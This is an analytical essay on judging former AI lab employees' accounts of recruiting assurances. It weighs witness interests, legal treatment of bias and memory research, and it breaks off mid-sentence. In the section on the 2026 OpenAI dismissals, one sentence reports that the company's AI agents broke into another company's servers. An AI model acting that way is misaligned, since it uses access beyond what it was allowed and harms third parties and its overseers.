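Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 with a series of posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight (Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself. He thought OpenAI staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He urged researchers at the labs to call for different conditions (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

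Coxon accused Anthropic of dangerous conduct, but he did not say it had broken a promise to him. In *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios interview published the day after he resigned, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would happen next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He left before any of his Anthropic equity had vested.

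He had been at Anthropic for four months, so he joined around May 2026, after it dropped the pause commitment. He objected to a strategy that the company's leaders had defended openly for years. His resignation therefore shows that someone could join, find the company much as its leaders described it, and conclude that its strategy was reckless.

Some senior colleagues agreed with Coxon about the danger. Hubinger wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team and was speaking for himself, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob*, on a personal blog (paddo, 2026). These are statements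 against interest, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. They make it hard to argue that the company hides its view of the risks from recruits.

An earlier resignation comes closer to a complaint about the company's values. The head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team left in early 2026, writing that he had often seen how hard it was to "truly let our values govern our actions". He described constant pressure on staff to neglect what they cared about most. Meyer quotes this as a warning about a close-knit culture. His account is first-hand evidence of a gap between Anthropic's ideals and its daily work, though in the quoted passage he doesn't mention an assurance from anyone or say which decisions had troubled him.

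In November, three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Recruits may well have valued that culture more than any written policy. But hiring thousands of people can weaken a culture even if no leader breaks a promise. The former employees were anonymous, so readers can't tell when they joined or what they heard in their interviews.

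The harshest remark in the article came from Steven Adler, one of the twelve former OpenAI employees behind the 2025 brief, who never worked at Anthropic. He said many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was "the most likely company to get everyone killed". His remark is about the danger of the company's work, not how it treated recruits.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had tried to create a "race to the top on safety" and to show that a careful AI company could succeed commercially. "We remain true to our vision", the spokesperson said. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Anthropic has abandoned its founding strategy, because Amodei has described the strategy in those terms for years. But it doesn't address the much more specific commitment to pause.

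### Google DeepMind and military use

The best-known assurance at DeepMind dates from January 2014, when Google bought the company. DeepMind's founders reportedly set two conditions for the sale, that Google would create an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology and that the technology would never be used for military purposes. In 2024, TIME reported that the second condition also covered surveillance.

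These commitments are stronger than a remark in an interview because Google made them to DeepMind's founders, who could have refused to sell the company. But DeepMind's researchers were not party to the deal. They learned of the terms from their leaders or from the press, and had to rely on those leaders to hold Google to them. The full terms are not public, so it is unclear how long the military ban was meant to last or whether it covered Google's customers.

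Staff could never rely much on the ethics board. Google did not disclose its members, and an employee who thought a project breached the 2014 terms had no obvious way to complain to them.

In May 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees, roughly 5 percent of the staff, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. They were worried that Google's cloud business sold computing and AI services to armed forces, including Israel's. They asked leaders to investigate, cut off military users' access to DeepMind's technology, and create a new body to prevent such use in future. They argued mainly that the contracts conflicted with DeepMind's mission and Google's published AI Principles.

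In 2018, after staff protested a Pentagon contract, Google pledged in its AI principles not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Every employee could read that pledge, whatever they knew about DeepMind's sale to Google in 2014, so it was a sensible one to cite. Google said its work complied with the principles and that its main contract with the Israeli government was not aimed at weapons or intelligence work.

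DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, also answered the letter at a staff meeting that June. According to notes that TIME reviewed, she told employees that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. This is one of the clearest assurances on record at any of the labs, because a senior executive was replying to a direct question about future conduct. But it was narrower than the request in the letter. DeepMind could honor it while Google's cloud business sold its models to an army, as long as DeepMind itself didn't design or deploy the military application.

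Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who had co-founded DeepMind and led it through its sale to Google, co-wrote the post announcing the new principles. The post argued that democracies should lead in developing AI. People who had joined DeepMind because of the pledge could no longer point to a public rule against such work. In April, the Financial Times reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join a trade union, partly to challenge the company's defence contracts.

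Staff who joined before the sale to Google probably have the strongest complaint, because they chose an independent laboratory and then heard that Google had accepted limits on how it would use their work. Researchers hired between 2018 and February 2025 could rely on the published pledge, but those hired later joined after the company had publicly dropped it. The limits on publishing that Google DeepMind introduced at about the same time are a separate grievance, which also affected researchers who had no objection to military work.

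The issue returned in early 2026, when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow its models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Amodei refused, because this could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an amicus brief supporting Anthropic, as did Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and hundreds of staff at the two companies signed an open letter urging their own executives to take the same position (Meyer). Those who signed the brief did so in a personal capacity. The brief and the letter show that many people at Google DeepMind still wanted limits like those of 2014, but not that anyone had promised them such limits when they were hired.

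Hassabis is no longer chief executive, so staff have also lost the leader most closely associated with the 2014 terms. Google has promised "research autonomy" under his successor, but that alone would not give the lab any say over which customers Google sells to.

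## What the witnesses stand to gain or lose

Almost everyone who has described these assurances has a reason to prefer one version of events. Joshua Achiam, who testified for OpenAI, owned more than $10 million of its equity. Todor Markov, who accused OpenAI's chief executive of lying to staff, works for a competitor. An interest is anything a witness could gain or lose depending on what people believe. Bias is a slant in the testimony. An interest can cause bias but doesn't always, and loyalty or a grudge can bias a witness who has no money at stake.

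### How courts treat an interested witness

American courts once barred people with a financial stake in a case from testifying. Courts now let such people testify, and the jury decides how far to believe them. The leading decision on bias is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Abel* (1984). John Abel was on trial for bank robbery, and an accomplice, Ehle, testified against him. Abel's side called another prisoner, Mills, who said Ehle had admitted planning to accuse Abel falsely. The prosecution then had Ehle tell the jury that all three men belonged to a secret prison gang whose members swore to lie for one another.

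An appeals court thought the jury should not have heard this and reversed Abel's conviction. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that shared membership was evidence of possible bias even without proof that Mills had adopted the gang's beliefs. Mills could still testify, but his membership was a reason to give his testimony less weight.

The court in *United States v. Abel* described bias as a relationship that might lead a witness to slant testimony "unconsciously or otherwise", so a sincere witness can be biased too. *Jones v. McGrath* (2008), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, repeats that bias can come from liking, disliking or fearing a party, or from self-interest. The witness in that case feared that the defendant would have him killed. An employee who fears for her job has a much milder version of the same problem.

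Excluding witnesses who have something to gain or lose would leave almost nobody to ask about recruiting. Anyone who heard a lab's pitch and accepted the job became an employee, usually with equity, and then either stayed or left for their own reasons.

A statement against interest is one that would harm the speaker if people believed it or acted on it. Federal courts sometimes admit such statements as an exception to the hearsay rule when the speaker can't testify, on the theory that people seldom say things that damage their own finances or legal position unless they believe them. The same reasoning is useful outside court. Andrew Ho, who spent eight months as a researcher at OpenAI, thinks AI labs are greatly overvalued, although he holds about $700,000 of OpenAI equity (Roytburg (2026), in *'I'm just stuck'*). He may be wrong, but it is hard to see how he would profit from saying the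 labs are overvalued.

### Which way each interest pushes

Equity gives former staff a reason to protect the lab's reputation, particularly while it prepares to sell shares to the public. This incentive is easiest to see with a complaint such as "OpenAI broke its word." A warning that AI could kill everyone is harder to classify, because investors can also take it as a sign that the technology is extraordinarily powerful. Jacob Coxon seemed to have this in mind when he told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

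Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He risked little by agreeing about the danger, since Anthropic's leaders say similar things. Admitting that the company had no plan for the hardest part of its work was more clearly against his interest.

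A former employee who now works for a rival has an incentive to criticize the old employer. Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman both moved to Anthropic in 2024, as Fortune noted, and OpenAI answered the former employees' brief partly by pointing out where some of them now worked. But the opinion may have led to the job, since a researcher who stops trusting OpenAI on safety will naturally look at Anthropic. It therefore helps to know whether she held the same view before she had the offer.

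The founders have the most to gain or lose. Musk's lawyers questioned Greg Brockman in court about his $30 billion stake in OpenAI (Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake* (2026)). Shortly before the trial, Musk asked that up to $134 billion go to the OpenAI charity rather than to him, according to Local News Matters. That removed one motive, but he still owned a competitor and was asking the court to remove Altman and Brockman. Because so much money is involved, the founders' emails from 2015 to 2018 are much better evidence than anything they say now.

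Even unpaid advocates have an interest in making strong claims, because campaigns need attention. A witness with a book to sell has the same incentive and also earns royalties. After leaving Anthropic, Coxon began campaigning for governments to slow AI down. In November 2026 he told about 200 people at Stanford that the leading labs "only give lip service to slowing down" to appease employees and prevent a "mass exodus" (Grayson (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*). If he is right, labs are still giving staff insincere assurances to keep them. But he was inferring the companies' motives from their financial incentives, and the report of the event mentions no meeting or executive as a source for his claim.

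In an open letter in April 2025, former OpenAI employees urged regulators to halt the company's restructuring, Fortune reported. That goal gave them a reason to choose the memories that most helped their case, though it doesn't make those memories false.

Some advocates also have a less visible, opposing interest. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, supports Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated one of OpenAI's security incidents and is funded by a $36 million grant. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), another $40 billion a year of such funding depends on two stock-market listings. A critic whose next salary comes from that money would benefit if the labs' shares sold well.

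Concern for reputation can encourage a witness to speak out or to stay silent, depending on whose respect the witness wants. AI safety researchers admire resigning on principle. Investors in a start-up might see the same resignation as disloyal, so a former employee who needs their money has a reason to say nothing.

Even people with no money at stake want to justify their decisions. Someone who left disappointed will find it more comfortable to believe that the lab made a promise than to admit having assumed one. Someone who stayed for eight years is tempted to believe that the lab kept its promises or never made any.

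### The interests of the main witnesses

| Witness | Reasons to criticise the lab | Reasons to defend it or stay quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Todor Markov | Works at Anthropic, OpenAI's rival | Much of his savings is in OpenAI equity |
| Joshua Achiam | OpenAI disbanded the team he led three months before he testified | Still worked there when he testified, with equity worth more than $10 million |
| Rosie Campbell | OpenAI dissolved her team, and she had signed the brief against its restructuring | Any equity she holds is not public |
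| Jacob Coxon | Campaigns for slower AI development | Holds OpenAI equity, but none in Anthropic |
| Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni | OpenAI fired them | Any equity they hold is not public |

"A large fraction of my life's savings are in OpenAI equity," Markov wrote in a message to Goldman, adding that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. He gave no figure, and the message was not part of his sworn declaration. He also didn't say whether he had equity in Anthropic, which might gain if OpenAI lost. Without knowing how much equity he had in each company, outsiders can't tell which outcome would have been better for him financially.

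The figure for Achiam is firmer, because he gave it under oath and had no reason to exaggerate it. According to Local News Matters, he first said that his stake was substantial but that he didn't know its exact value. Musk's lawyer Alexandra Eynon then asked whether it was more than $5 million and whether it was more than $10 million, and he answered yes both times. The American Bazaar also reported a value above $10 million. The true value could be far higher.

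Achiam also had some reason to be unhappy with OpenAI. 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that the company had disbanded his team and then moved him to a post with no power to review products before launch. He still told the jury in May that OpenAI was deeply committed to safety. In July he announced that he was leaving for no specific reason. His departure doesn't contradict his testimony, but it would be useful to ask him again now that OpenAI no longer employs him.

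Coxon's figures are consistent. Anthropic's staff have to stay six months before any stock vests, and he left after four, two months short. The interview's headline says he "gave up his equity", but he left before he owned any. The amount he would have received is not public. His OpenAI equity gives him a financial reason to go easy on that company, but he still criticized it, saying its staff had thought less about the stakes than Anthropic's had.

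These witnesses probably had little money at stake in what they said. Suppose Markov's declaration raised Musk's chance of winning by one percentage point, and a win would have halved the value of OpenAI's equity. Markov's expected loss would have been half a percent of his holding. If Achiam's testimony lowered Musk's chance by the same amount, it would have protected about $50,000 of a $10 million stake. Few people would risk prosecution for perjury for a gain that small compared with what they already have. Unconscious bias is a more realistic worry about Achiam, because it is easier to think well of a company that has made you rich.

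### What a financial sacrifice shows

A person who gives up money to say something is much less likely to be saying it for money. When Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, he expected to lose equity that he estimated at about 85 percent of his family's net worth. He may have lost nothing in the end, but his refusal is just as strong as evidence of his sincerity, because he expected the loss when he refused.

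Sincere people are often mistaken, and making a sacrifice doesn't make a witness know more about what happened in a meeting. People have given up more than Kokotajlo did for causes that contradict each other, so some of them must have been wrong.

It also matters which belief a witness made a sacrifice for. Kokotajlo made his to stay free to criticise OpenAI, and Coxon made his to leave a race he thought reckless. Neither did so to assert that a recruiter had promised him something, so their sacrifices add almost nothing to the evidence on that point. A more relevant case would be an engineer who turned down a settlement from a lab because it required her to deny having received an assurance, but no such case is public.

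### The 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

Of the interests a witness may have, companies most readily mention a grievance over dismissal. OpenAI and three of its former safety researchers argued publicly over such a grievance in October 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed Wang, Korbak and Balesni for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later the three published a letter denying that they had mishandled anything. They addressed it to OpenAI's safety bodies, including the board's safety and security committee, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

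Employees fired by OpenAI alleged that the company had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Korbak said the company told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, the evaluation organisation OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident in which its AI agents broke into another company's servers. He said talking to METR was his job. A letter stated that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping advanced AI open to monitoring, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

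OpenAI replied on 9 October that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but didn't specify what the researchers had shared or which policies they had broken.

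Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher whose job is to brief an outside investigator may share something that he considers necessary and the company considers secret. The messages and the policy in force that day would do much to settle the matter, but neither is public. OpenAI also has an interest, because admitting that it had punished people for raising safety concerns would hurt its standing with regulators, recruits and investors.

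OpenAI had been through similar disputes before. The Decoder reported that in 2024 the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed plans to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO. Repeated cases like these are a reason to examine each one more closely, but they don't show that the company's stated reasons were false, since an employer with thousands of staff will sometimes dismiss a safety researcher for ordinary misconduct.

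The three researchers wrote in their letter that their former colleagues were now "afraid to speak" in ways that "until last week" had been an integral part of working at OpenAI. This is the letter's most useful line as evidence of what the company was like to work for. People with a grievance might be expected to say that the culture had always been bad, but the researchers said it had encouraged open disagreement until they were fired. That claim is easier to believe because it helps the company and doesn't serve their complaint about its priorities.

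### Who speaks and who doesn't

Even if every witness were accurate, their accounts together could give a misleading picture of what recruits were told. Suppose a lab hired 100 people in one year and gave 20 of them a firm assurance about nonprofit control. When the lab changes its structure years later, 10 of those 20 speak out about the assurance, and 4 of the other 80 speak out about something else. A reporter who collected all 14 accounts would find that 10 of them, or 71 percent, described an assurance that most recruits never heard. The accounts would prove that the lab gave the assurance to some recruits, but they would be a poor guide to how many received it.

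Before May 2024, former OpenAI staff who had signed exit agreements could not speak freely, so the public heard mostly from the few who had refused to sign and from anonymous sources. The silence of the others is not evidence that they were satisfied. The twelve former employees filed their brief eleven months after OpenAI began releasing people from the agreements, which also helps to explain why they waited so long.

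The releases covered criticism, but duties of confidentiality remained. In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published a letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that they offered few details. Such agreements would have that effect, so vagueness about internal meetings shouldn't count heavily against a witness. Vagueness about a job interview is harder to excuse, because a candidate may not have signed anything yet.

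Contented employees have little reason to testify. Nobody asks them to, their employer may prefer that only its spokespeople talk to the press, and a job that matches its description isn't news. In May, Fortune (2024) pointed out that many dozens of people at OpenAI still worked on safety, and that it was unclear whether they shared the concerns of those who had left. By August 2024, around half of the safety-focused staff had left. Those who stayed may have thought the leavers were wrong, or agreed with them but decided they could do more from inside, and some may have been waiting to sell their equity.

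Safety and policy staff made up most of the brief's signatories, although they were a small part of the company. They had probably heard more about governance when they were recruited, and they cared more when it changed. They also tend to know one another, which makes signatures easier to collect. Criticizing OpenAI may be less risky for their later careers, since a safety nonprofit or a rival lab won't mind it, while an engineer who starts a company may need OpenAI as a supplier or an investor.

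The lawyers chose the witnesses at the Oakland trial, and neither side was trying to find a typical employee. Judge Gonzalez Rogers gave each side a fixed number of hours and had court staff time them, so every witness used time that another could have had. Musk's side used some of its hours on Campbell, and OpenAI used some on Achiam.

Lawyers also choose which parts of a witness's knowledge the jury hears, so the same witness can help both sides without lying. Musk's team used testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI ended its case with recorded testimony from Murati and the former director Tasha McCauley to show that building advanced AI required enormous investment.

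### Surveying a whole joining cohort

The best correction for all this would be to survey everyone in a joining cohort, including those who never volunteered testimony. A researcher could send the same questions to everyone OpenAI hired in, say, 2019 and 2020. The first should be open, such as "What did anyone tell you about how the company was governed?" The survey should mention the nonprofit only later, since starting with "Did they promise you nonprofit control?" would suggest the answer. It should also ask who told them, whether they still have any emails or notes, where they work now and how much equity they hold. If people with large stakes and people with none gave similar answers, financial interest would be a poor explanation for those answers.

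Such a survey could be skewed because the people with the strongest feelings would reply first. The researcher would have to follow up with those who did not reply and report how many there were. Some people would stay silent unless OpenAI confirmed in writing that they could answer. The company could make that easy by waiving confidentiality for conversations about hiring, and its willingness to do so would also be informative.

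The survey should also include candidates who turned the lab down. They heard the same pitch from the same recruiters, and some probably still have the recruiting emails. But they never received equity or lost a job at the lab, and they don't have to justify years spent working there.

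## How well people remember what they were told

Former employees who hold no equity, bear no grudge and aren't campaigning for anything can still misremember an old job interview. People usually described these conversations in public only years later, and almost nobody recorded them. Psychologists have studied this problem by comparing recordings of conversations with what the speakers later remembered.

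### How much of a conversation people keep

Researchers usually divide a recorded conversation into "idea units", the smallest pieces that carry a meaning, and count how many a person can reproduce in any wording. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin (2018), who reviewed this research for its use in court, put recall at 0 to 20 percent after delays of several minutes to several weeks. In one study they cite, 128 people tried to recall a seven-minute conversation five minutes after it ended. They recalled 10 percent on average, and individual scores ranged from 0 to 40 percent. In another study, after three or four days, people remembered about 6 percent of their own statements and 3 percent of their partner's.

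People forget much more than they invent. When reporting freely, they tend to leave out whatever they are unsure of, so the details they give are reasonably likely to be right, even after a long delay. But in the study with a three- or four-day delay, only 56 percent of the statements that people attributed to their partner were accurate. The most common errors were things they had read before the conversation and conclusions they had drawn that nobody had stated.

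Both errors are easy to make when remembering a job interview. A candidate who reads OpenAI's Charter on Monday and meets a recruiter on Tuesday may later remember the recruiter telling her what she had read. If the recruiter calls nonprofit control essential, she may conclude that it will last, and years later remember him saying that it would. She would then be reporting an assurance he never gave, though neither of them had lied. A recollection is therefore much better evidence that a recruiter talked about nonprofit control than that he promised it would continue.

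How much a witness remembers also depends on whether they took part in the conversation or only listened. *Remembering conversation in group settings* (Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 groups of three. Two people talked for five minutes while the third sat just as close, playing computer chess, and then they swapped roles. After a 20-minute video, the overhearers recalled significantly less than the people who had been talking. Staff at a company-wide meeting fall somewhere in between, because the speaker is addressing them but most never reply, so they should remember less than they would from a private interview.

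### John Dean and the Watergate tapes

The best-known test outside a laboratory came from the Watergate scandal. In June 1973, John Dean, President Nixon's former counsel, described dozens of meetings to a Senate committee in such detail that some writers called him "the human tape recorder". The committee then learned that Nixon had been secretly recording conversations in his office. In *John Dean's Memory*, Neisser (1981) compared Dean's account of two meetings with the published transcripts.

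Dean's account of the first meeting, held nine months before he testified, was mostly wrong. He testified that Nixon began by praising his work and saying he was pleased that the criminal charges had stopped with a minor figure. Nixon said neither of these things at the start of the meeting. He did compliment Dean later for putting his fingers in the leaks, but Dean forgot the phrase. Dean also remembered warning Nixon that the cover-up might unravel, when he had told him that nothing would come "crashing down". Neisser thought Dean was describing the meeting as it should have gone.

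Dean did much better on the first hour of the second meeting, in March 1973. He had prepared a report for Nixon, delivered it more or less as planned, and probably gone over it many times since. He forgot almost everything said after another aide came in. Nixon had said repeatedly that day that he could raise a million dollars to pay off the burglars. Dean remembered the remark but placed it in a meeting eight days earlier, and "very vividly" recalled Nixon rolling back his chair to say it.

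Neisser found that Dean often failed to remember even the gist of a particular conversation. People nevertheless often cite this study to show that we remember the gist of what was said but not the words. Dean did remember the theme of many conversations, and he was right throughout that Nixon knew about the cover-up and wanted it to succeed. Neisser called such memories "repisodic", meaning that a person seems to remember one episode but is actually remembering something that happened repeatedly.

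Two meetings described by one ambitious man can't show how common this is, and Neisser guessed that Dean reconstructed more than most people would. Still, the pattern suggests that a former employee who wishes she had asked whether the nonprofit would stay in control may come to remember that she did.

### Hindsight bias

Anyone describing OpenAI's early assurances today knows what the company did next, so their account may be subject to hindsight bias, the tendency to misremember what one expected or believed before learning an outcome. Fischhoff (1975) gave people a passage about a historical or clinical event with four possible outcomes. Some also read a sentence naming one outcome as the true one, which was false for most of these groups. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, and people who had been given an outcome rated it as more likely than those who had read only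 the passage.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat this experiment and two failures. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants. Seda and colleagues failed in 2025 with 431 people in Brazil, and concluded that the original experiment may not replicate well. The failures are a reason not to assume the bias always occurs, though studies with other designs support it.

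Fischhoff compared different people, whereas an employee is trying to remember her own earlier expectation. To test that kind of memory, researchers record people's expectations before the outcome and ask them to recall those expectations afterwards. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) found the bias with both methods. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' memories of what they had expected shifted towards the outcome, but they rated that outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had beforehand.

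Hindsight bias would weaken a recruit's memory of having trusted OpenAI. Suppose she was 80 percent confident in 2020 that the nonprofit would keep control. After OpenAI announced in 2024 that it planned to end that control, she would remember having been less confident, perhaps 70 percent. Hindsight bias is a better explanation for people who say they knew all along, including Todor Markov, who concluded that the Charter had always been a facade, and any executive who now recalls that everyone expected the company to change. Disappointment may have the opposite effect and make a vague remark look like a promise, as it seems to have done with Dean.

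### Witnesses who have talked to each other

Former colleagues meet, read each other's posts and sometimes sign the same letter. In *Memory conformity*, Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003) studied how such contact affects memory by showing the two members of each pair different videos of the same crime, so that each saw some details the other could not have seen. Some pairs then discussed the event, and everyone took a recall test alone. Of the people who had talked, 71 percent reported at least one detail they had learned only from the discussion. People aged 60 to 80 were no more likely to do so than people aged 18 to 30.

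In *When Eyewitnesses Talk*, Wright, Memon and colleagues give three reasons why witnesses adopt each other's accounts. A witness may not want to contradict a friend, may think the friend has the better memory, or may come to remember a detail the friend mentioned as something she saw herself. They cite the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing as an example. Three employees were present when Timothy McVeigh rented the truck. Two of them thought McVeigh had been alone until they talked to the third, who was confident that McVeigh had brought an accomplice. The FBI now thinks the supposed accomplice was an innocent customer who came in the next day.

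Discussion can also improve testimony. *Recounting a Common Experience* reports that pairs of witnesses interviewed together gave more accurate accounts because they corrected each other's mistakes. The effect probably depends on whether people feel free to disagree. Two former colleagues who argue over what happened in a meeting may both end up with more accurate accounts of it. A group preparing a public complaint has less reason to dwell on its disagreements.

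### How much are twelve witnesses worth?

Twelve people signed the 2025 brief describing the late-2020 meeting at OpenAI. The strength of their combined testimony depends heavily on whether their accounts are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each person is three times as likely to report that Sam Altman stressed the nonprofit's importance if he did as if he didn't. One person's report then triples the odds that he did, while twelve independent reports multiply them by 3¹², or about 531,000.

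Now suppose that the accounts are correlated, so that if one person is wrong the others tend to be wrong in the same way. A standard formula from survey statistics converts a number of correlated observations, *n*, into an equivalent number of independent ones, where *r* is the correlation between any two:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Twelve witnesses with a correlation of 0.5 count as 12 ÷ (1 + 11 × 0.5), or about 1.85 independent witnesses. Together they multiply the odds by 3 to the power of 1.85, or about 7.6.

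| Witnesses | Correlation | Count as | Multiply the odds by about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 12 | 531,000 |
| 12 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 62 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 8.8 |

If a reader initially sees a 20 percent chance that Altman said it, twelve independent witnesses would make her almost certain, but twelve witnesses with a correlation of 0.5 would make her only about 66 percent confident. At that correlation, a group of any size is worth no more than two independent witnesses. Adding one person who had never spoken to the others would help much more than enlarging the group, because that person's account would triple the odds again, from 7.6 to about 23 times their initial value.

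The calculation is crude. Nobody has measured either the factor of three or the correlation. The formula describes how precisely correlated measurements estimate an average, and using its result as an exponent on the odds is a shortcut. The calculation also treats every pair as equally correlated, although two signers who drafted a paragraph together are less independent than two who have never met. Only correlated *errors* reduce the value of testimony, so it isn't weakened when witnesses agree because they all heard the same speech.

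A jointly signed brief is still closer to the second case than the first, because all twelve people signed the same text. One of them could have read a detail in a draft and then thought they remembered it, and someone who missed the meeting might have trusted those who were there. But any of the twelve could have objected to a sentence they knew was false, and they had their reputations to protect.

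### Executives forget too

The same caution should apply to executives as well as former staff. In *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, Golden (1992) asked chief executives to describe their firms' current strategies. Two years later, he asked them to recall what those strategies had been. In 58 percent of cases, the two accounts did not match. Golden thought the errors were systematic and might come from poor memory or a wish to make past conduct look better.

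Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997), in *Retrospective reports in organizational research*, re-examined the study and thought the situation "not so dire". They argued that later accounts are usable if the questions behind them are reliable and valid. If a question is so vague that an executive might answer it differently next week, a different answer two years later doesn't prove that he forgot anything. Golden (1997), in *Further remarks on retrospective accounts in organizational and strategic management research*, replied that his critics had not fully represented his research and had compared it inappropriately with other studies. But the two sides gave similar practical advice, as Miller and colleagues also warned against using such accounts indiscriminately.

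Their dispute suggests asking lab leaders about events that other people and records can confirm, such as which finished models they held back in 2022, for how long, and whom they told why. An executive asked only what Anthropic's policy on the frontier was that year may describe the past in light of the present.

People often remember their own words better than other people's, which gives executives one advantage in recalling what they told candidates. In an experiment that Brown-Schmidt and colleagues cite, participants recalled 16.7 percent of their own contributions after a week and 12.7 percent of their partner's. But a co-founder who has interviewed hundreds of candidates will mostly remember the pitch he usually gave. The candidate had perhaps three such conversations that year, and one of them changed her life. If he says he would never have told her that the company would stay behind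 its rivals, he may be inferring that from what he believes now.

### The 2020 meeting and the frontier dispute

More than four years separated the OpenAI meeting from the brief. The research supports some parts of the signers' recollections much better than others.

| Part of the recollection | How far to trust it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Altman presented nonprofit control as important | A long way | It is a theme, and he repeated it in public for years |
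| Recruiters often used it as a selling point | Fairly far | Repetition strengthens a memory, even if separate conversations blur together |
| Someone turned down another job because of it | Far for the decision, less far for the reason | Few people forget refusing a job, but they can revise why they did |
| Altman, and not a colleague, said it first | Less far | People forget who said something sooner than they forget what was said |
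| He said it at that meeting in late 2020 | Not far without a calendar or notes | Dean moved a memorable remark to the wrong day |
| He used the word "paramount" or "critical" | Hardly at all | People rarely keep exact words for years |

The signers' memory of the meeting may therefore be partly a repisode, in which a single occasion stands for many on which Altman made the same point. If so, they are right about what OpenAI's leaders kept telling staff, but might still be wrong about what was said that day. Their testimony would still support the claim that the company promoted its governance. It would be much weaker evidence that Altman promised at that meeting to keep the nonprofit in charge, because whether he made a promise depends on his exact words.

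The argument over whether Anthropic promised in 2022 not to push the frontier is harder to settle, because the people who disagree were mostly in different conversations. Even two honest accounts of the same conversation may hardly overlap. Somers (2023), in *Brown-Schmidt's study shows benefits, limits of contemporaneous notetaking on memory for conversation*, reports that when Sarah Brown-Schmidt and her collaborators recorded 21 pairs of people talking, both partners accurately recalled only 4.7 percent of the idea units a week later. This makes it easier to believe that an investor and an engineer remembered different parts of what Dario Amodei said.

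Evan Hubinger said he never heard senior staff commit to holding back from the frontier. People forget most of what they hear, so failing to remember a single remark is very weak evidence that nobody made it. But Hubinger spoke to senior staff regularly, and people tend to remember a message they hear repeatedly. His account is therefore decent evidence that holding back was not a standing promise in the conversations he had, and much weaker evidence about what Amodei told somebody else in October 2022.

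One strength of Gwern Branwen's account is that it describes a single long conversation he took part in. Its most specific claim, that Anthropic would release only "second-best models", is also the riskiest to rely on, because it might be his own summary of a looser answer. People in these circles had also been discussing Anthropic's strategy since that conversation. When the argument became public in March 2024, anyone joining it could read what others remembered before adding their own version, so later contributions are weaker evidence than separate interviews would have been.

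### Better records and better interviews

A record from the time is more useful than any interviewing technique. In the study of 21 pairs, one person in each pair wrote a memorandum just after the conversation. The memoranda were 91 percent accurate but contained only 24 percent of the idea units, so a promise missing from someone's notes may still have been made. Writing also affected what people remembered. A week later, the note-takers recalled 46 percent of what they had written down and 9 percent of what they had not. *Memcons* reports that they remembered more than their partners, but no more accurately.

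Few recruits write memoranda, but many will have left other traces:

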